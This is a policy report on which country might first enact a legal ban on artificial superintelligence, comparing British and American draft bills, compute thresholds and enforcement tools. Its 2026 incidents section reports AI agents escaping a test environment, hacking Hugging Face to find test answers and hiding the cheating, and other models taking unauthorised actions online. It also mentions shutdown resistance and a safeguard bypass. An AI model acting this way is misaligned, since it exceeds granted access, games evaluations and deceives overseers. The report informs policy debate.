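# Which Country Could Plausibly Enact a Superintelligence Ban First

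## Superintelligence, the calls to ban it, and what being first would mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has publicly shown such a system, though several of the largest AI companies name it as their goal. Since late 2025 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to forbid it, and in September 2026 members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to do so. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, tied the two bills to a rising fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Neither bill has become law, and no country has yet enacted a superintelligence ban, meaning a binding legal rule that forbids developing ASI.

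Advocates of a ban define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026). A witness from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, gave a committee of the House of Commons of Canada a stricter definition: smarter than the smartest humans "at every mental task". A system that outperformed every mathematician and programmer but was poor at interpreting photographs could meet FLI's definition and fail the stricter one. ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, has also defined superintelligence by the danger it poses. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let a British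 minister shut down data centres in an emergency, describes superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That wording does not require the AI to be smarter than a person, so a very good hacking system might qualify. The British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that people still debate how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

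Frontier AI, as distinct from ASI, refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a few years, so a rule about frontier AI covers a changing set of products, all of which may fall well short of ASI. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Regulators like compute because it is measurable and requires large buildings full of chips.

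In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human direction. If each new system is also a better researcher, the cycle can speed up. One witness told the House of Commons of Canada that AI companies are racing to automate their own research for this reason. The worry predates these companies. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened a hearing with physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that AI would "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate" while slow biological evolution held humans back.

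### Why control might fail, and why some doubt it

The case for expecting a loss of control starts from how companies make today's models. Engineers train a model on enormous amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is opaque even to them. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside these systems. Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, argues that research on steering AI is falling behind research on making it more capable, so the gap will be widest when systems become cleverer than the people checking them. A laboratory that solved the problem would still have no power to stop a careless rival. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for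 the London defence think tank RUSI, the former UK defence secretary Des Browne compares ASI with nuclear weapons, which he describes as instruments that cannot improve themselves, replicate or resist a shutdown.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly because experts disagree about how capable future AI systems will be, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. A severe loss of control needs all three to go wrong, so a sceptic has to doubt only one of them. For example, AI may never get good enough at long-range planning and evading oversight, or it may do so but show no tendency to use those skills against its operators. Other critics think talk of doom is hype for the industry and would rather society dealt with AI's human-scale effects, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*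 reports. The evidence so far is mostly about behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that current systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and it proposes tracking early signs such as shutdown resistance and autonomous replication.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no specific measure. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that developers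 could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead.

The statement's signatories were a deliberately unusual mixture. Hardin lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also invited the public to sign. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the total for the first weeks, and FLI later listed 134,015 signatures. Signing online takes almost no effort, and that total is small beside the electorate of any large country, so the prominent names probably had more political influence than the count. An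 opinion poll that FLI released on the same day as the statement is better evidence of what the wider public thinks.

A law based on the Statement would have to settle who judges when scientists agree and which country's public must be persuaded, because the Statement specifies neither. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. A critic in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) read it as a ban and called it futile and potentially dangerous. In March 2026 a coalition of campaign groups repeated the Statement's two conditions in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, the declaration also opposes any AI design that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist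 a shutdown.

### The incidents of 2026

The idea had already reached Parliament on 29 January 2026, when the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government in a debate about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But it was a run of accidents that gave legislators concrete examples to cite.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes the breach to two models, while Axios counts more than a thousand agents. Both can be right, since a company can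 run many copies of one model at once. The agents coordinated, took steps to hide the cheating, and acknowledged in messages to each other that they were going against their instructions.

Other companies then checked their own records. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and on 30 July reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems. In August it found a fourth, dating from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to a mistake in an outside firm's test set-up, which left the models connected to the internet. It also describes a separate case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Meta confirmed an incident in August.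 In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). OpenAI's was therefore the first such break-in the public heard about, but at least two others had already happened.

None of these systems was superintelligent by FLI's definition, and every incident happened during testing. Several began with human error, including Google's, according to Kerns. The OpenAI case is harder to dismiss because the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them and then tried to hide what they were doing. That supports the pessimists' view of how AI tends to behave. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, was more struck by the companies' failure to monitor the tests in real time.

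The US senator Bernie Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced a bill on 3 September. That same day, OpenAI released a model that its president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI of roughly human breadth. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel called the attack "an early warning shot" in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, and promised a bill that would prohibit ASI on British soil.

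### Where companies build frontier AI

Most frontier AI comes from the United States. One speaker in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) listed Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as Californian companies. China comes second, with developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The United Kingdom has one leading frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and that the American firm NVIDIA designs most of the chips. Other countries mainly buy access to AI, on terms that Washington can change. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off.

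### What "first" can mean

British parliamentarians have a strong claim to have been the first to endorse a superintelligence ban. Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's campaign, but that campaign asks for "binding regulations" on the most powerful AI, which need not include a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) covers a more direct letter, in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

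The first bill has also already been introduced, and September's two bills came so close together that their order hardly matters. Introducing a bill takes only one willing legislator. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI as 'toolkit' developed to support AI projects* notes that Sobel's is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

That leaves the first enacted ban still to be claimed. A ban is enacted once the competent authority has passed it as binding law. In some countries, a government order would be enough. An enacted ban may still not be in force. The UK Parliament passed the Easter Act 1928 to fix the date of Easter, but no government has ever brought it into operation. A superintelligence ban could likewise be enacted and then wait for a minister to choose a start date.

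The first country to enact a ban might well not be the first to stop a real project with one, which is what campaigners care about most. A state with no frontier laboratory could pass a ban next month and bring it into force the same day without ever having a project to stop. A ban in California or London would apply to companies now working towards ASI.

### Bans, pauses and licences

An unconditional ban applies from its start date regardless of what other countries do. A conditional ban takes effect only when other named countries adopt the same rule, so a government can pass one without giving its rivals a lead. The Statement on Superintelligence is not a conditional ban in this sense, because its conditions govern when the prohibition ends and don't make its start in one country depend on action by another.

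A pause is temporary and usually wider than a ban, since it also halts work on systems that fall short of ASI. Sanders has asked for both an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Under a licensing rule, a developer may go ahead once a regulator is satisfied. FLI itself signed a 2023 joint letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Russell reads the Statement as merely requiring adequate safety, which is closer to licensing than its word "prohibition" suggests, and a government under pressure could adopt a licensing rule and call it a ban.

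Supporters also disagree about what should come first. Browne and Sobel want Britain to prohibit ASI at home and then assemble a coalition. Lord Hunt's question concerned an international moratorium. A government that prefers the international route has a reason to pass no ban, or only a conditional one, until other countries agree.

### Three tests for a candidate

Whether a country could go first depends, to begin with, on political support among the people who can pass the rule. Support from seventy of the many hundreds of lawmakers in the two Houses of Parliament is a start, but a hostile cabinet can outweigh it. Public opinion matters to the extent that it influences the people who can pass the rule.

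Industry exposure is how much a country's economy, investment and security depend on developing or using frontier AI. A highly exposed country would lose more from a ban, and its companies have both a motive and the money to fight one. Such a country could still enact a ban, because a country that hosts the laboratories is also closest to any accident.

Institutional capacity covers the legal powers, staff and technical skill that a state needs to pass a ban, detect violations and stop them. A state can have some of these without the others. AISI, for example, has the skill to test frontier models, but as Browne points out, companies submit to its evaluations voluntarily, and it has no regulatory powers to halt a project.

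Countries with more to lose from a ban also tend to be better able to enforce one. The United States ranks first on both counts, while a small state with no AI industry could vote for a ban with little to lose but might struggle to recognise a violation.

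## How the proposed bans define what they forbid

A law banning superintelligence has to define what counts as a violation in words that a judge can apply to one company's project. This is harder to do for superintelligence than for most forbidden things, because no one has built it and perhaps no one ever will. A law against nuclear weapons, by contrast, can refer to devices that governments have built and tested, and to the enriched uranium or plutonium that they need.

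Both bills create serious crimes, so loose wording matters more than it would in a policy paper. Prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and people have a right to know beforehand what the law forbids. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, also requires criminal laws to be clear. "Smarter than humans" would be a poor legal definition because it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or who measures.

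Drafters can define a forbidden system in three ways. An outcome definition describes the harm the system could do, such as overthrowing a government. A capability definition describes the tasks it can perform and how well. An input definition measures something used to make it, usually compute. The British and American proposals use all three, in different proportions.

### The British draft

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a complete draft statute of 42 sections. The published copy looks like a working draft rather than a text Parliament has printed. It has no parliamentary bill number, and several cross-references point to the wrong place. For instance, the penalty for ignoring safety precautions is attached to a subsection about the minister's own duty to review an assessment. The text that Sobel puts to the Commons may differ, because MPs often introduce a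 private member's bill as little more than a title and publish the wording shortly before the first debate.

The draft defines ASI by the damage a system can do, without reference to its intelligence. The definition covers any AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends partly on how strong the state's defences are. If another country copied the formula, the same model could be ASI there and lawful in Britain, since a system that could overwhelm the police of a country of half a million people might pose no serious threat to Britain. "Circumvent" is also a low bar, because criminals get round the police every day with ordinary tools, so the main limit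 on the definition is the requirement of serious damage to national security.

ControlAI adds a second layer of precursors, meaning things that the law restricts because they are steps towards ASI. Some of these are resources. The home secretary would have to list compute as one and could make suppliers keep records of who uses it, but the draft sets no numerical limit. Four others are skills:

- breaking into computer systems;
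- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- acquiring money or credit on a scale that buys infrastructure or staff;
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological or nuclear weapons.

A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". A system can still be found independent if human involvement is nominal or consists of carrying out the system's instructions.

The last category is the "precursor accelerant", a research goal that would make ASI significantly more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research and development. That covers AI systems that choose hypotheses, design training methods or develop specialised chips, if they act with "material autonomy". An AI system has that autonomy if it shapes the agenda or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the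 law by having a researcher sign off every stage, even after only a glance at a long document. ControlAI's section on skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the section on accelerants has no such provision.

The main offence, in section 7, is to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop an ASI system or facilitate its development, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Section 7(2) defines "facilitate" very widely, to include any activity designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills, as well as work on an accelerant. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would regard it as a meaningful increase. It is not a defence to the intentional offence that the defendant hoped to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as an adjunct to other research.

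Under section 8, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk and they either failed to consider it properly or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same expertise and resources would not have. The court presumes a substantial risk once the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Breaking the government's rules on precautions establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Those rules would have to require screening training data for material that teaches precursor skills. A developer gets no credit for precautions that would only manage an ASI after someone had built it.

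Section 9 makes deploying or operating an ASI system a separate offence, and section 14 makes it a crime to intentionally pursue an accelerant. All of these offences carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same ceiling as in Britain's Online Safety Act 2023. The court must also order the forfeiture of the models, data, code and hardware involved, and normally their destruction. Employees who take part also commit the offence unless they can show that they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The prohibitions bind the Crown, so the government could not build its own ASI.

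The draft applies only to activities in the United Kingdom, but an activity counts if a substantial part of its technical, computational or organisational steps takes place there. It would probably cover researchers in London running a project on chips in Texas, but it would not cover a project run wholly from California.

A government could enact this ban and put off much of its effect. The Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, but the four skills and automated research would become precursors only when the home secretary made regulations specifying them. The draft requires the home secretary to do this but sets no deadline, although it allows only six months for the rules on whistle-blowing. Until those regulations were made, prosecutors would have little more than the outcome definition to work with.

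### The American bill

The American bill defines ASI first by capability and then by outcome, and its wording changed between announcement and introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary by Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat sponsoring the bill in the House, defined ASI as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI also qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

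The bill that the two introduced on 23 September has a narrower first test. As Stan describes it, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that roughly equals an ordinary adult at a broad range of written work might have met the test in the September summary, but beating people at most things is much harder. The bill's second test now refers to the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

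In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) responded to the earlier version of the bill. Although Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised the AI industry and asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, he objected to a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years.

The bill would also ban precursors to superintelligence, and more strictly than ControlAI's draft. According to an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the text defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical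 or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including a system used only inside the company.

Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compared the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

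### Compute thresholds

The American bill defines its temporary pause by computing input, covering systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

Compute thresholds have a legal precedent. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to determine which developers have transparency and reporting duties. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in Congress for federal testing,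 also defines advanced AI by 10^26 operations. In all three, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may continue if it meets the added duties. No existing law uses a compute threshold to forbid a model outright.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take under 12 days, and they would reach 10^26 in about 116. Developers have to plan a run of that size, pay for it and find a building for it, so they know beforehand whether it will cross the threshold. A prosecutor could prove the number of operations from records, which definitions based on outcomes or capabilities don't allow.

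But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations and developers can cheaply add abilities to a finished model. A few months after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in 2024, university researchers were giving existing models similar skills for less than $5,000. If the last step to superintelligence is a modification of that kind, a threshold on training runs could miss it. A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary products as chips improve. The 2025 federal bill allows for this by letting the responsible secretary propose a new definition, and the European Commission can likewise amend the EU's figure.

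### The same three cases under each method

The table shows how the definitions differ by applying them to three products: a current frontier model, a specialised system that designs proteins for drug research, and a model that a security company trains to find flaws in its customers' software.

| Case | Outcome definition | Capability definition, with precursors | Input threshold (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
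| Current frontier model | Probably outside | Inside the American bill; the British draft restricts improving it | Inside |
| Protein-design system | Outside | Outside the British draft while scientists direct it; arguable under the American bill | Normally outside |
| Model that finds software flaws | Outside | Probably inside both | Depends on size and on how the law counts |

The frontier model falls outside the outcome definitions, because no one has shown that a current system could defeat the British state, let alone humanity. The July break-in at Hugging Face comes closest, but it falls far short of serious damage to national security. The two proposals treat precursors differently. The American bill covers possession, so a company would break the law by keeping a model with a listed trait. The British draft targets improvement, so a company could keep selling its existing model unless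 the home secretary issued an emergency direction, but would run a serious legal risk by training a better one. General training that happened to improve hacking skill would trigger the presumption of substantial risk, and the company's defence would then depend on its precautions.

Protein-design systems are the easiest for a well-drafted ban to leave out. Such a system may outperform every biologist at its one task, but it does not beat humans in most domains. A scientist chooses the target and decides what to make, so the system is not designing dangerous technology independently in ControlAI's sense. But the American trait covers helping to design weapons, which a tool that only follows instructions can do. Some systems that design medicines may also help a person design toxins, depending on the model, and the developer may not know until somebody tries.

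The security company faces the greatest legal risk. Suppose it is based in London and trains its model to find weaknesses so that engineers can fix them. Such a tool often confirms a flaw by exploiting it on a test machine, and a model that can do that unaided can probably also break into other people's computers. The training is then an activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill, which counts under section 7(2) as facilitating the development of ASI, even if nobody at the company has any interest in superintelligence. The benefit to customers is no defence. On a plain reading, the company's directors would face a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

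They could argue that finding a flaw is different from gaining access, and that an engineer directs the important steps. A judge might also hesitate to apply such a serious offence to defensive work, and the sentence would have to reflect the offender's role and precautions. But the draft contains no licence or exemption for authorised security testing, which would be the obvious fix. The draft may even cover ordinary programming, because the government's rules must deal with abilities that are not precursor skills themselves but are likely to transfer to them, and coding is an obvious candidate.

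The compute threshold would cover the company only if its model were very large, and a small firm would more likely adapt an existing one. Coverage would then depend on whether the law counts the compute used in the original training. California's law counts both that compute and the compute used for later modifications.

### Does a line drawn early ban too much?

The American bill has drawn the sharpest version of this complaint. An article in Reason relies on the sponsors' own statement, in their publicity, that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits, and any one trait is enough for a system to be banned. By the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories are building now. The article also cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates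 AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in this way.

This reading of the text is hard to rebut. A press release would not prove in court what a particular model can do, but a prosecutor would have little trouble finding an expert to say that frontier models can hack. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call, which is true of small and specialised systems but does not address frontier models. The bill's licensing plan is also in tension with its permanent ban on precursors. It would create a department to license advanced AI after the pause, but the ban could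 leave that department with few advanced systems it was allowed to license. Under the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model might become lawful again once its developer had removed the banned trait, if developers can do that reliably.

Supporters could define the ban by outcomes alone and forbid only systems able to disempower humanity. Lawyers who advise technology companies see an obvious weakness in that. A company's counsel will look for a way around the statute, and ordinary testing cannot disprove the claim that "our system could not overthrow a government." The proof would come only when the system did it, too late for a trial to help. On this view, the law needs to define what is illegal by thresholds and abilities that someone can check.

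Precise lists can also fail. The US ban on semiautomatic assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, named particular models, listed features and limited new magazines to ten rounds. Courts could apply it, but critics complained that many of the listed features had more to do with a gun's military appearance than its power, and that some hunting rifles it still allowed were deadlier. If drafters of a superintelligence ban list the wrong precursors, they could likewise suppress useful tools while dangerous research moves to an unlisted method.

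The drafters' best reply is that banning precursors draws the line where someone can still prove a violation and act on it. Evaluators can already test whether a model breaks into computers unaided, compare it with last year's model, and explain the difference to a jury. ControlAI's structure therefore makes sense, since the skills are the rule companies would encounter in practice and the outcome definition covers methods nobody foresaw. Its weakness is that the same maximum penalty applies throughout, so a security firm that improves a hacking tool could be punished as severely as a laboratory that sets out to build ASI.

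Automated AI research is probably the most defensible precursor to ban, because it is closest to the feared mechanism and has fewer innocent uses than hacking skill. Casar seems to be moving towards this approach. In November, according to Reason, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and pointed to the September bill as a guide to how it would work. The September bill uses the term once and does not define it. A narrower law would still have to define how much help from AI turns a human research project into an automated one, and ControlAI's test of approval at each stage is the more developed answer of the two.

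The definition also affects which country could plausibly enact a ban first. Any government, including one that hosts the leading laboratories, could ban AI capable of overthrowing it, because no existing product would violate the ban. A ban that also covers precursors would restrict current work as soon as it took effect, burdening whichever countries have companies training the models.

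## What a state needs to detect and stop a banned project

To enforce a ban, a state would have to learn where large amounts of compute are and who uses them, work out what a training run is for, test the resulting model, order a halt, and punish the people responsible. ControlAI's draft includes powers for each step and shows what enforcement would look like in practice. Governments can already test models, and the United States has forced a company to switch off two of them. But governments are much worse at finding out what happens inside a laboratory before it releases anything.

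### Finding the chips and their users

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. They need land, planning permission and a grid connection, and they use chips from a handful of suppliers. It is harder to know who is using the chips, because a cloud company can rent computing time in one building to thousands of customers.

Section 12 of ControlAI's draft requires compute providers to track who uses their chips. The home secretary designates providers, starting with those that hold a significant national share of compute. Each designated provider must keep a register of its customers, recording who they are, how much compute they get and what they want it for, "so far as is known to the provider". It must also regularly report its total capacity and any customer above a set share of it. Any provider, designated or not, must report suspicions that someone is using its chips for an offence, much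 as British banks must report suspected money laundering.

A developer could stay out of the returns by splitting its rentals among providers. Suppose ministers set the share at 5% and three providers each have 100,000 chips. A developer that rents 4,000 from each stays below the threshold at every provider, yet at 10^15 operations a second per chip, its 12,000 chips could together perform 10^25 operations in about ten days. Splitting one run between distant buildings is slower and technically difficult, which gives the state some protection. The rentals would still appear in the three providers' customer registers, but an official would have to request all three and notice that the names belong to the same developer.

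A laboratory that owns its chips may have no customers to register, but the home secretary could still designate it because section 12 covers anyone who controls compute in the United Kingdom. Its return would show how much capacity it had but little about what it was doing.

### Learning what a training run is for

The purpose listed in a register is whatever the customer told the provider. Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer is running and how much power they draw, but customers expect privacy over the rest. Training used to be fairly easy to recognise from outside, because it kept thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Developers now do much of it by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the successes, and generating those attempts looks much like ordinary use. Even if an official could confirm that a company was training a model, they could not tell from the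 chips' activity whether the training was improving its translation or its hacking.

Engineers have proposed hardware that would keep a tamper-resistant record of a chip's work, but no government relies on it yet. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists verification among the underdeveloped areas of AI security and suggests that AISI work on one or more of these areas with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research.

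Until such tools exist, an inspector would have to read the code and question the staff. Section 25 of the British draft allows this through "challenge inspections", a term also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The home secretary, rather than a judge, authorises an inspection, either because a company already has duties under the monitoring rules or because there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. Inspectors may enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records and demand explanations. They may not enter private homes, which leaves a small gap because people can start a training run from a laptop at home.

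### Cheap advances and unreleased models

A register of chips cannot detect a more efficient training method. A researcher can find one by experimenting on small models, and the laboratory can then use it in a training run of ordinary size. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25 two years later and about 10^24 after four, when many more companies could afford it. The government could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then be monitoring a growing number of harmless projects.

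Evidence of an advance that needs little compute is in research notes, internal messages and the memories of a few employees. ControlAI's draft therefore depends on insiders more than its long list of powers suggests. Section 24 requires the government to set up anonymous channels for whistle-blowers and give them immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Section 23 provides lighter treatment for people who report their own accidents or help expose someone else's offence. These are probably the most useful clauses in the draft for catching such research.

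Models that a company keeps for itself are also hard to find. Outsiders can test a model once it is released, but a laboratory that uses its best model internally to run experiments may never announce it. Such internal use is also the most likely setting for recursive self-improvement. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. In the United States, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

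The British draft lets inspectors demand access to "any AI system", released or not, but they have to know or suspect that it exists.

### Testing the model

Testing is the step that governments do best. AISI has examined many frontier models before release. *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so a clean test result is soon out of date.

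A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. The testers may not have found the right prompt or given the model enough time, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. AISI warned in July that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A state with a small testing budget may therefore pass a model that a richer state would ban.

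Another weakness is that a developer who knows the test questions can prepare the model for them. Section 25 therefore lets inspectors run their tests without the company watching and bar it from keeping or copying the test design and detailed results. Outside testers currently have no comparable power. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

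Testers can cause accidents too. After a model took unauthorised actions online during an AISI test, AISI stopped the relevant work and investigated. Narayan's statement describes real-time monitoring of future tests and tighter limits on internet access. A country that set up a new testing body to enforce a ban would need the same precautions from the first day, when the body had the least experience.

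### Ordering a halt, and punishing those who refuse

The British draft gives the home secretary two ways to stop work quickly. Section 26 allows a suspension notice if the home secretary reasonably believes that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to ASI. The notice specifies how long it lasts. Section 29 allows an emergency direction without a suspected violation, if the home secretary reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security, and that the direction is necessary. The direction lasts up to six months, and each renewal requires a fresh review and a statement to Parliament. The emergency power would be unusable at first because it too depends on the home secretary's regulations on precursor skills.

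A US government order in June has already led a company to take AI models offline, as Rasser (2026) describes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned to the public after 18 days.

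The episode shows that a determined government can act within a day against a company on its own soil. The legal basis was weak, however, because the department relied on export-control law, and lawyers dispute whether a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server has received an export. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks. The order also covered only access to finished models, so it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training the next one.

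A state cannot recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then run a copy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that such models are difficult to control after release. A ban therefore has to stop a model before its weights are published.

Punishment depends on the evidence that the earlier steps produce. Under the draft, developing ASI carries up to life imprisonment, while obstructing an inspector, ignoring a suspension notice or concealing records carries up to two years, so a guilty director might reasonably choose to obstruct the investigation. Preservation notices, which forbid a company to delete or alter data, help only if they arrive before it has done so.

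### A London team and a data centre in Texas

Section 38 limits the British offences to activities of which a substantial part takes place in the United Kingdom. If forty researchers in London write the training code, choose the data and start a run on rented chips in Texas, their work should meet that test. The offences would also cover an executive in California who directs the team, because section 38 includes people who control British activities from elsewhere. Britain would still need the United States to extradite that person.

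If the researchers moved to California and only the project's head stayed in London, approving budgets by video call, it would be unclear whether the draft applied. The court may consider funding decisions and powers to cancel a project when it decides whether a person directed an activity, but the activity itself must still be partly British. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether one person's approvals are a "substantial part" of the organisational steps. If the head moved too, the draft would no longer apply.

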